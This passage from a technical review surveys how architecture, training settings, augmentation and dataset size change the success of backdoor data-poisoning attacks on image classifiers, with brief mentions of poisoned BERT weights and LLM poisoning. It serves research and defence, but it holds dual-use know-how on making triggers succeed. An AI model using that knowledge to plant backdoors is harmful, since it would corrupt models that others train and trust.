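The toy assumes that clean inputs do not contain the trigger feature at all. Suppose instead that the feature varies a little in every input, with mean zero and variance v. Any weight on it then adds noise to every prediction, at a cost of (v/2)w², and the condition for a flip becomes

ps² > L + v

Natural variation in the data therefore works like extra weight decay against the trigger. A corner that is always black has no variation (v = 0), so it does not have this effect.

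The statistical analysis of Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of models. The attacker shifts a fraction ρ of the inputs by a constant trigger η and relabels them. Wang and colleagues call the attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on clean and on triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean data. They prove that

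error on triggered inputs ≤ (error on the poisoned data as a whole)/ρ + C × (h/ρ)^α

where C and α depend on how the error is measured. The quantity h measures how often clean data stray far from their class average in the trigger's direction. A longer trigger makes h smaller, and so does a direction in which the clean data vary little. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds.

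For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the squared length of the trigger has to grow in proportion to ln n for the attack to succeed, where n is the size of the training set. This is because success is defined relative to a clean model, whose error keeps falling as n grows. It does not mean that an existing backdoor gets weaker as data accumulate.

Two assumptions limit what the analysis can show about training. It assumes the poisoned dataset is as easy to learn as the clean one, so the error falls at the same rate on both, which removes most of the effects of hyperparameters. It also holds ρ fixed while n grows. The analysis leaves open whether an attack can succeed with a vanishing share of poison, with a conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

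The experiments support the theory's general claim more than its details. In a two-dimensional simulation with 20% poison, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class averages. That was also the direction of least variation, so the simulation cannot show which of the two properties lowered the error. On images, with 5% poison and a small square patch, Wang and colleagues raised the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 out of 255. The ASR of a ResNet rose from 72% to 99% on MNIST and from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10. MNIST corners are black, so a higher value there is a larger change to the image. CIFAR-10 corners are usually not black, and a value of 1 changes most pictures more than a value of 30 does, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about how the size of the change affects ASR.

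If the attacker can enlarge the trigger only in the training data, a larger trigger can weaken the attack. In the toy model, the learned trigger weight w = 2ps/(ps² + L) rises with the training trigger's size s until s = √(L/p), then falls because a large trigger needs only a small weight to fit its labels. With p = 1%, L = 0.001 and a test trigger of size 1, training on a trigger of size 1 gives the triggered input a score of +0.82, and the attack works. Training on a trigger of size 2 lowers the score to −0.02, and the attack narrowly fails.

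Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that the same thing happens in regularised linear models with about as many dimensions as training examples. Their formula for the weight on the trigger has the same form as the toy model's, Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is the strength of the training trigger. They then trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, varying the strength of the training trigger and keeping the test trigger fixed. Averaged over 25 runs, the ASR peaked at a moderate training strength and then declined, while clean accuracy kept rising. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results because they enlarge the trigger in both training and testing.

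### Models that learn their own features

In the toy model, the feature that carries the trigger has a fixed size, and training changes only the weight on it. This resembles retraining only the last layer of a downloaded network. When the victim trains the whole network, the features also adapt to the poison.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared the two cases in an exactly solvable model, a linear classifier with one added neuron that squares its input. For the linear classifier alone, success depends on the poisoned fraction times the square of the trigger strength, as in the toy. Once the neuron lines up with the trigger, its output grows with the square of the trigger strength, and success depends on the poisoned fraction times the fourth power of that strength. To use a hundredth of the poison, an attacker then needs a trigger about 3.2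 times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear classifier.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, squared error and a neuron that lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the neuron by gradient descent, its alignment reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained networks with frozen and with adaptable features on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks with adaptable features learned the backdoor from a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate. Estimates based on a linear model, including the toy model, can therefore underestimate how vulnerable a network is.

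*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies attacks that use a single poisoned example. Such attacks can also work in the toy model if the trigger is large enough. With 50,000 training examples and L = 0.001, one poisoned example suffices once s exceeds about 7.

### What the toy cannot predict

The clearest gap in the toy model is the optimiser. The step count above depends on p because gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, and rare examples produce a small average gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam, if every batch were the full dataset, p would drop out of the step count almost entirely, and the model would learn a rare trigger about as fast as a common one. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a batch size of 128, about 88% of batches contain no poisoned image,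 so the gradient for the trigger comes in bursts, and the formula does not describe how Adam handles them. The toy model also does not explain why the choice between Adam and SGD affected the convex polytope attack but had no clear effect on feature collision in the experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues.

The toy model also cannot rank architectures, because s includes the whole effect of the architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer may represent the same patch as features of very different sizes, and the formula does not predict those sizes. The toy model also keeps the ordinary features from changing in response to the poison, as they do in a real network.

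### Near the threshold and far above it

Real images do not all score exactly −1. Suppose their clean scores follow a bell curve around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best w stays the same because it depends only on the average score. The ASR is the share of triggered images that flip.

| ps²/L | Average score of a triggered input | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 13% |
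| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 99.9% |

If the victim doubles the weight decay, ps²/L halves. This cuts the ASR from 87% to 50% when the ratio starts at 2, but has almost no effect on the ASR when it starts at 100. Here, the resistance point, which is the poisoning rate at which ASR reaches about half of its possible rise, is L/s².

Cinà and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a trigger intended to make the networks classify images from each class as the next class.

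| Network | Epochs | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

With 5% of the data poisoned, training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised the ASR of ResNet18 by 11 points and that of ResNet50 by 9. With 15% poisoned, it raised either by less than one point. The ASR gap between the two networks also shrank, from about 30 points at 5% poisoning to about 6 at 15%. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 98.9% throughout, so it did not reveal these differences. The table doesn't report variation between runs, which matters for the gains of less than one point but hardly for the larger ones.

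Headroom protects a strong attack against moderate changes, such as a doubled weight decay or a shorter training schedule. But if cropping removes the patch from the image, s falls to zero and no poisoning rate is high enough for the model to learn the trigger.

In the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues, the choice of network had a large effect on WaNet and none on BadNets, which may have been because the two attacks were at different distances from their thresholds. If BadNets was far above its threshold on every network and WaNet was near its threshold on some, a comparison at a single poisoning rate would show an effect of architecture only for WaNet. Lowering the BadNets poisoning rate until its ASR began to fall would show whether architecture affects BadNets too.

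## Which architectures and training settings change attack success, and in which direction?

Abad, Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with BadNets at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and found differences between networks. These rates are well below the 5% at which Tajalli and colleagues saw none. With a black patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, VGG had the highest ASR, most clearly at 0.5%. ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up as the rate rose, while AlexNet had a lower ASR than the others in almost every setting. This is what we would expect if each network has its own threshold.

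Abad, Xu and colleagues compared VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). All four networks started from pre-trained weights, and the victim trained them for 20 epochs. The researchers repeated each configuration five times and trained more than 10,000 poisoned models in all.

### Convolutional networks

Abad, Xu and colleagues attribute the differences in attack success to capacity, since a larger network can fit a rare pattern from a handful of examples. VGG, the largest of the four networks, is consistent with this, but AlexNet was harder to backdoor than GoogLeNet despite having about ten times as many weights. AlexNet and VGG also end in nearly identical layers. The researchers suspect, but are not certain, that the placement of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, explains part of the gap. Federated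 learning, in which many parties train one shared model, provides some support for the capacity explanation. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), a VGG17 with 20 million weights was easier to backdoor than a MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million.

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared ResNet-50 with NasNet and NasNet-Mobile, two networks designed by automated search. They fine-tuned ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, which has 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. They replaced 10% of the images in the target class with triggered images from other classes, which is about 1% of CIFAR-10 and 2% of Flowers.

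The attacks used four triggers: a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, faint vertical stripes over the whole image (the sine trigger), and a faint overlay built from directions in which the training images vary little (the low-variance trigger). Each attack success rate (ASR) below is an average over all possible target classes, with one run per class.

| Dataset | Network | Fixed square (%) | Random square (%) | Sine (%) | Low-variance (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
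|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75 | 64 | 24 | 26 | 87–89 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65 | 58 | 18 | 6 | 87 |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 81–83 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 61 | 90 | 55 | 69–74 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74 | 53 | 63 | 6 | 92–93 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 43 | 79 | 16 | 86–87 |

ResNet-50 was the easiest network to backdoor, or tied for easiest, with every trigger on both datasets. The gap between networks depended on the trigger. On CIFAR-10, attack success differed across the three networks by at most seven points for the fixed square and by 49 points for the low-variance pattern.

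Clean accuracy does not explain why some networks were easier to backdoor than others. On Flowers, the least accurate network was the hardest to backdoor with three of the four triggers, but on CIFAR-10 the least accurate network was the easiest. Training time does not explain the differences either. Truong and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which happened after 15 epochs on average for ResNet-50 and 27 for NasNet-Mobile. NasNet-Mobile trained longest but had the lowest ASR on Flowers with most triggers.

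Truong and colleagues also took all the poisoned images from a single class instead of from every non-target class, keeping the poison count the same. ASR fell by 18 to 46 points, but the ranking of the three networks on each dataset did not change.

The low-variance trigger did worse than the analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests. They found that a trigger works best in a direction where clean data vary little, but their result concerns the inputs themselves, and a pre-trained network may respond weakly to a faint pattern, however unusual it is.

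Wu and colleagues designed BackdoorBench to compare attacks under one protocol. The 2024 version covers four datasets, five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and four networks: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional design) and the transformer ViT-B/16. Each network has a basic training recipe without extra tricks. Testing 12 attacks against 16 defences in these settings, along with undefended runs, gave 11,492 results.

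To compare architectures, Wu and colleagues ran five attacks on the three convolutional networks. Blended, which mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, had a similar ASR on all three. BadNets did best on VGG19-BN, as Abad, Xu and colleagues also found. But SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers change from image to image, generally did worst on VGG19-BN. This reversal occurs within one benchmark, so differences between laboratories cannot be the cause. Clean accuracy is also unlikely to be the cause on CIFAR-10, where VGG19-BN reached 92.1% and the other two 92.4% and 93.7%.

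To find the cause, Wu and colleagues showed each trained network a half-poisoned set of images. For each neuron, they measured the share of poisoned images among those that activated it most strongly, then recorded the highest share in each layer. This highest share tracked ASR closely. In VGG19-BN it varied a great deal between attacks and was sometimes low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and which VGG lacks, amplify the trigger's signal. They call these observations preliminary. A training procedure that suits VGG badly could also lower the scores of WaNet and BppAttack, because BackdoorBench classifies both as attacks in which the attacker controls the training. This would not explain SSBA's scores, because SSBA only poisons the data.

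### Vision transformers

Two papers found that using a transformer does not protect against backdoor attacks. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) showed that BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack both work on transformers. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) concluded from tests of BadNets, WaNet and two other attacks that transformers are "at least as vulnerable" as convolutional networks. BadNets was slightly more successful on transformers.

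The 2026 results of Tajalli and colleagues seem to conflict with that, because WaNet was far less successful on ViT-Small than on ResNet18 at the same poisoning rate. ViT-Small's low clean accuracy might explain the gap. Its 80.6% is typical of transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, while the ViT-B/16 in BackdoorBench reached 96.6%, which probably required pre-trained weights. A transformer that has not learned the ordinary task well may also fail to detect the slight warp that WaNet uses as its trigger. However, Adap-Blend was more successful on the same ViT-Small than on ResNet18, so poor clean accuracy is not a general defence. Training one transformer from random weights and again from pre-trained ones, with the same attacks at several poisoning rates, would settle this.

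### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

One of the two main conclusions of Abad, Xu and colleagues is that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch. They inferred this from transfer-learning experiments on AlexNet and did not test training from scratch. When they froze every layer except the last, ASR was nearly zero. When they unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the end, ASR jumped once the whole final block could change.

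Freezing the feature layers may have stopped AlexNet from learning the backdoor, but ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet learned it with theirs frozen, possibly because they still had trainable batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers throughout the network. AlexNet has none, so its frozen version had much less freedom to adapt. The experiment therefore shows that a network with very few adjustable weights may fail to learn a patch, but it provides little evidence about training from random weights.

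Seddik and Seddik also found that networks learned the backdoor from a smaller trigger when the features could adapt. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the opposite for clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels. Feature collision and convex polytope did much better against a victim who retrained only the last layer of a known network than against one who trained from scratch. The kind of attack, rather than the poisoning rate, explains the conflict, since the rate was 1% in both tests. A dirty-label patch requires the network to learn a response to the patch, which is easier with more trainable layers. The older clean-label attacks depend on a fixed set of internal representations, which a newly trained network does not share.

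A victim may also train on poisoned public data and then fine-tune on a small trusted set. Truong and colleagues set aside 19% of their data for this fine-tuning. After a few epochs on these clean images, ASR in the settings of the table above was between 2% and 18%, with little change in accuracy. ASR still varied by architecture. With the fixed square on Flowers, it was 18% for NasNet, 8% for ResNet-50 and 5% for NasNet-Mobile. Overlay triggers that were much more visible sometimes still worked after the clean training.

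### Optimiser and learning rate

Truong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, no one had evaluated how the choice of optimiser affects backdoor poisoning. Three years later, Abad, Xu and colleagues still left the question to future work. They had used Adam almost everywhere and changed to SGD only where Adam gave poor clean accuracy, so their results cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the network and dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that the original tests of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks used only victims pre-trained with Adam, but they added augmentation when they switched to SGD, so their results do not isolate the optimiser's effect either.

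*BackWeak* (2025) compares optimisers more directly, on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class part of ImageNet. The attack fine-tunes a model on triggered images with a very low learning rate. It worked with both SGD and Adam, and the paper concludes that the optimiser has only a minor influence. The result may apply less to an ordinary victim, because the attacker does the fine-tuning and can choose settings that suit the attack. The learning rate also differed, at 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam, to keep the steps comparably small. The comparison therefore suggests that the optimiser matters little when step sizes are matched, but a victim choosing between two default recipes would not match them.

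The effect of the learning rate depends on where the poison is. If the victim's training data are poisoned, the toy model predicts that a higher rate helps the attacker, because the weight on the trigger reaches its threshold sooner. If the backdoor came with downloaded weights and the victim's data are clean, a higher rate helps the victim, because it moves the weights further from where the attacker left them.

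*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) showed this second effect in BERT, a language model that users commonly fine-tune for their own tasks. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the measure of success was the share of triggered reviews whose label flipped, which is equivalent to ASR. Every attack worked at a learning rate of 0.00002. The two older attacks began to weaken at 0.00005, the top of the usual range for BERT, and fell below 50% at 0.00007. The paper's own attack kept working until the rate was so high that training failed. A defender could therefore get quite different results by fine-tuning the same poisoned BERT at two learning rates that are both near normal.

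### Batch size and epochs

Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, released a toolkit for producing large numbers of poisoned models with the data, network and training settings specified in advance. They wanted to make results easier to repeat, and argued that it was unclear whether findings for one trigger and training method carried over to others. In a demonstration on a large set of poisoned MNIST classifiers, trigger type, poisoning rate and batch size all affected whether the backdoor took hold. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger, flagged about 18% of these models.

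In the toy model, larger batches weaken the attack unless the victim also raises the learning rate. MNIST classifiers alone are weak evidence for a general rule about batch size, particularly as studies often change batch size for convenience. Abad, Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 32 for Tiny ImageNet, to fit their hardware's memory. Their comparisons between datasets therefore include a fourfold difference in batch size.

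The evidence on epochs is clearer, but it comes mainly from Cinà and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where longer training noticeably raised ASR only at the lower poisoning rate. Truong and colleagues used early stopping, which makes the number of epochs depend on the architecture, so comparing networks also means comparing training lengths.

### Regularisers

Weight decay lowers ASR in the toy model and in the simple classifiers of Cinà and colleagues. Truong and colleagues tested four other regularisers, which act on a network's internal representations or output scores instead of its weights. Logit squeezing penalises large output scores. Contrastive loss pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. Soft nearest-neighbour loss is similar but gives more weight to close neighbours. Manifold mixup trains the network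 on blends of two images' representations, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

One experiment compared regularisers on ResNet-50 models trained on Flowers, with a fixed black square as the trigger. Each regulariser, and a baseline without one, was run ten times for each of five target classes, giving 250 models with all other settings held constant. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 82% without a regulariser. Soft nearest-neighbour loss reduced it to 51%, with a slight drop in clean accuracy. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it by less. Manifold mixup did not change clean accuracy or reduce ASR, possibly because a blend of a poisoned and a clean image still contains part of the trigger and part of the target label, so the model learns the same association.

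Truong and colleagues conclude that regularisation usually lowers ASR but can have no effect or raise it slightly. An ASR of 51% is still a working backdoor. Results varied more between runs with soft nearest-neighbour loss than with the other methods. Chance and minor settings can also change ASR by several percentage points. The same network, dataset and trigger had an ASR of 75% in the comparison of architectures, which used one run per target class, and 82% in this comparison.

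### Trigger size and poisoning rate

The other main conclusion of Abad, Xu and colleagues is that trigger size affects ASR more than the poisoning rate does. The comparison is reasonably fair because both the poisoning rate and the trigger's area rose fourfold. The poisoning rate went from 0.5% to 2%, and the side of the square patch went from 4% to 8% of the image's width. In a linear classifier that works on raw pixels, s² is proportional to the patch's area, so both changes would have the same effect on ps². Their networks were more sensitive to trigger size than such a classifier would be.

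On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, enlarging a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image width raised ResNet's attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, AlexNet's ASR was around 10% with the two smaller patches, which probably means that the attack failed, and up to 80% with the largest. The poisoning rate hardly mattered when the patch was large, but when it was small, a higher rate sometimes raised ASR sharply. A strong trigger puts the attack far above the threshold for success, so adding more poison has little effect.

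Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, extended the tests to text, sound and graph data (networks of linked points, such as social networks). Larger triggers were more effective in most cases there too. All five researchers also worked on the study by Abad, Xu and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. Wu and colleagues provide separate support in BackdoorBench. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, they varied settings related to each attack's trigger strength, such as the patch size for BadNets and the mixing proportion for Blended, and ASR changed strongly. For WaNet, one setting made no difference until the other reached a certain level. These hyperparameter tests varied the attacker's settings, so they do not show how an attack responds to the victim's learning rate or weight decay.

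Trigger position matters as well as size, and the best position depends on the dataset. In the experiments of Abad, Xu and colleagues, small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny ImageNet, they nearly always failed in the corners but worked in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. Less conspicuous triggers needed a higher poisoning rate. At a 2% poisoning rate, the highest ASR was 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Tajalli and colleagues measured a far higher ASR for WaNet on ResNet18, but they poisoned 5% of the data, so the results may not conflict.

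### Variation between repeats

Differences between configurations are hardest to measure near the threshold, where repeated runs of the same configuration can give completely different results. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) compared a plain neural network with a neuro-symbolic model, which combines a network with logical rules, over five random seeds. For one target class, the plain network's ASR was 10.1% with either 0.5% or 1% of the data poisoned. At 2% it averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 35.2 points. The neuro-symbolic model stayed at 10.2% with almost no variation.

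The backdoor probably took hold completely in one run and not at all in the others, because four runs at an ASR of 10.1% and one at 98.1% would have exactly this mean and large standard deviation. A study that trained each model once would have reported an ASR of about 10% or about 98%, so two such studies could have reached opposite conclusions about which design is safer. Clean accuracy averaged 98.4% and varied by only 0.2 points.

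### The factors compared

In the table, "good" evidence means that separate research groups found the effect, "moderate" means one controlled study or several indirect ones, and "weak" means theory alone or an experiment that changed several things at once.

| Factor | Direction of effect on ASR | Strength of evidence | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional design | VGG is the easiest to backdoor with small patches | Good | VGG is generally the hardest for triggers that change from image to image, and networks hardly differ when the attack is strong |
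| Network size | Larger networks tend to have higher ASR | Weak, because design changes along with size | AlexNet is larger than GoogLeNet but harder to backdoor |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | No consistent direction | Weak, because clean accuracy and starting weights differ | On ViT-Small, WaNet did much worse and Adap-Blend better |
| More trainable layers | Higher for dirty-label patches | Moderate | Older clean-label attacks nearly fail when the victim trains from scratch |
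| Later fine-tuning on clean data | Lower | Moderate | Very visible overlay triggers and attacks designed to survive it |
| Optimiser | Unclear | Weak | Little difference in *BackWeak*, where the attacker matched the step sizes |
| Higher learning rate, poison in the training data | Higher if training time is short | Weak, from the toy model | No gain expected once weight decay sets the limit |
| Higher learning rate, backdoor in downloaded weights | Lower | Moderate | An attack designed to survive fine-tuning |
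| Larger batches | Lower for a fixed learning rate and number of epochs | Weak, from the toy model, though batch size did matter on MNIST | A learning rate raised in step would cancel much of the effect |
| More epochs | Higher near the threshold | Moderate | Almost no gain at high poisoning rates |
| Stronger weight decay | Lower | Moderate, from theory and simple classifiers | Little effect on a strong attack |
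| Regularisers on representations or scores | Usually lower | Moderate, from one network and one dataset | Manifold mixup |
| Larger trigger | Higher | Good | Patches in the wrong position, or triggers enlarged only in the training data |
| Higher poisoning rate | Higher | Good | Little effect when the trigger is large |

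## How do dataset size, augmentation and the choice of poisoned examples change attack success?

The data pipeline determines how many poisoned examples the model trains on, how often it trains on each one, and whether the trigger is still visible after augmentation. The same poisoned examples can therefore produce different backdoors in two victim models with the same architecture and hyperparameters.

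### Poisoning rate and poison count

A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 images in CIFAR-10 and about 12,800 in ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the data. Repeating this on ImageNet-1K would take 75 images if success depends on the number of poisoned images, or about 1,900 if it depends on the poisoning rate.

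In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how dataset size affects a backdoor in CLIP, a model that learns from photographs paired with captions. They put a patch on some photographs and gave them captions describing the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it remained effective up to about a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

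This fits the toy model, in which the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome for a fixed number of epochs (30 here) until the poisoning rate is so low that weight decay sets the limit. However, batch size could also explain the weakening, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs within a batch, and with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, only about one in 39 batches of 1,024 pairs contains any poison.

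Attack success on language models also seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). But this is not a general rule. When Schwarzschild and colleagues increased the dataset size and kept the poisoning rate at 1%, the success rates of the four attacks they tested changed in different directions.

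The number of classes also limits the poisoning rate of clean-label attacks. Poisoning a whole class gives a maximum rate of 10% in CIFAR-10, 1% in CIFAR-100 and 0.1% in ImageNet-1K. Abad, Krček and colleagues tested defences at rates from 0.5% to 20%, so their clean-label attack could not match the rates of the other attacks on ImageNet-1K. In that range, a defence cannot be tested against clean-label and dirty-label attacks at the same rate on ImageNet-1K.

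The practical limit on poisoning is lower still. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of a class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified that class's clean test images, which the model's owner would notice.

### How augmentation changes a trigger

Cropping can remove a patch. The common CIFAR-10 recipe, with its four-pixel border, allows 81 different crops of each image. A three-by-three patch in the corner survives whole in 25 of them (31%), partly in 24 (30%), and not at all in 32 (40%). In the toy model, this has roughly the effect of cutting the poisoning rate to between 31% and 60% of its nominal value, which would defeat only an attack close to its threshold.

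Flipping moves the patch to the opposite corner in half the copies. A convolutional network can partly recognise the moved patch because it applies the same filters everywhere, but a classifier that treats each corner separately gets only half as many examples of the patch in its test-time position.

Some augmentations mix two training images. Mixup averages them, and their labels, in the same proportion:

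mixed image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

mixed label = λ × label 1 + (1 − λ) × label 2

When mixup combines a patched aeroplane with a truck at λ = 0.5, the patch appears at half strength and the label is half "aeroplane", so the patch and the label stay linked, as may also have happened with manifold mixup. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the labels by how much of each image is visible, but a small patch is usually either present or absent. The training images then include pieces of aeroplane without the patch that still count as "aeroplane", and sometimes a patch in an image that is mostly truck.

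### Measurements of strong augmentation

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They put a four-by-four patch on images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. An extended version, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), repeated the test with more runs and added two of the clean-label attacks from Schwarzschild and colleagues' study. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

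| Attack | Runs | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the whole target class (2020) | 4 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Patch on the whole target class (2021) | 20 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 14.1 |
| Patch on 10% of the target class (2020) | 4 | 57 | 42 | 23 |
| Patch on 10% of the target class (2021) | 20 | 45.6 | 23.9 | 7.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor (2021) | 20 | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (2021) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

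Mixup had no effect when every image in the target class had the patch, as expected from the argument above. CutMix worked in every case, and with the whole class patched it also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the model had to learn what the class looks like. The same attack and defence gave both 36% and 14%, so four runs are too few to settle much, particularly as each run uses a different pair of classes.

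The best augmentation depends on the attack. The 2020 study also tested the triggerless attack *Witches' Brew*. The "adaptive" column gives the success rate when the attacker computed the poison on networks trained with the same augmentation as the victim network.

| Augmentation | Success, attacker unaware (%) | Success, adaptive attacker (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
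| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout (blacks out a random square) | 60 | 81 | 91.6 |
| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| MaxUp with cutout (trains on the worst of four versions) | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |

CutMix, the best defence against the patch, was the weakest here against an unaware attacker. The two augmentations that stopped the attack lowered clean accuracy by about five and six points, so the title's "without an accuracy tradeoff" does not apply to them. Each figure comes from 20 runs, with a standard error of around ten points for rates near 50%, so CutMix's apparent improvement against the adaptive attacker may be chance, but four-image mixup's rise from 5% to 55% is too large to be.

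On ImageNet, *Witches' Brew* succeeded in 90% of ten trials without mixing, 50% with two-image mixup and 30% with four-image mixup.

Later results also vary by attack and dataset. In *A Robust Attack* (2025), random augmentation left BadNets, Blended and SIG (a clean-label attack with a striped trigger) at about 20% ASR on CIFAR-10, while SSBA kept about 43%. On MNIST, SSBA stayed at around 80% and the other three were below 60% for much of the training. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its baselines may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested attacks on victims who enlarge their dataset with synthetic images. Most existing clean-label attacks became weaker on average, and COMBAT lost 14.84%.

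### When augmentation fails or helps the attacker

Turner and colleagues found that ordinary crops and flips made a clean-label attack with a one-corner patch "essentially ineffective". When the trigger was designed to stay visible under this augmentation, the augmentation instead raised the attack's success. They suggest that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, so the model relies more on the trigger. In the toy model, augmentation would lower c, the score that a poisoned image gets from its ordinary content, which would increase the weight on the trigger. A study that tested only the one-corner patch would have concluded that augmentation is a defence.

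Augmentation can also fail as a defence because of how the victim applies it. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested backdoors in brain-signal classifiers with 5% of the data poisoned, and found that noise, rescaling, frequency shifts and weakened channels generally had no significant defensive effect. But the victims trained on the transformed signals together with the untransformed poisoned data, so every trigger remained in the training set in its original form. In image training, by contrast, random cropping usually replaces the original image with the altered copy.

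*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) found that weak augmentation raised ASR by 3.5 points on data with a few common classes and many rare ones, while strong augmentation lowered it, especially for the rare classes. The augmentation was part of training the network that generates the triggers, so the result applies more to the attacker's pipeline than the victim's.

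### Normalisation, resizing and order

There is little direct evidence on how normalisation affects attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it on attacks only together with augmentation. Normalisation alone raised the clean accuracy of their AlexNet variant from 74.0% to 74.5%. The toy model predicts that normalisation helps the attacker if the classifier works directly on pixels. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixels is about a quarter of the brightness range, so dividing by it makes the trigger four times as large and lowers the threshold sixteenfold. The effect on a modern network is probably much smaller, because batch normalisation already rescales activations inside the network.

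Resizing shrinks a patch along with the image. It can also change what an image shows, so a person who inspects the originals may not see what the model trains on. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) bases its attack on this effect.

The random seed normally determines the order of the examples, and often the starting weights too. Near the threshold, the seed can determine whether the model learns a backdoor, as *SilentCall* (2026) found for a language model. Order also matters for security when someone else supplies the code. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) showed that augmentation code itself can plant a backdoor, and recommends inspecting any external function.

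### Which examples carry the poison

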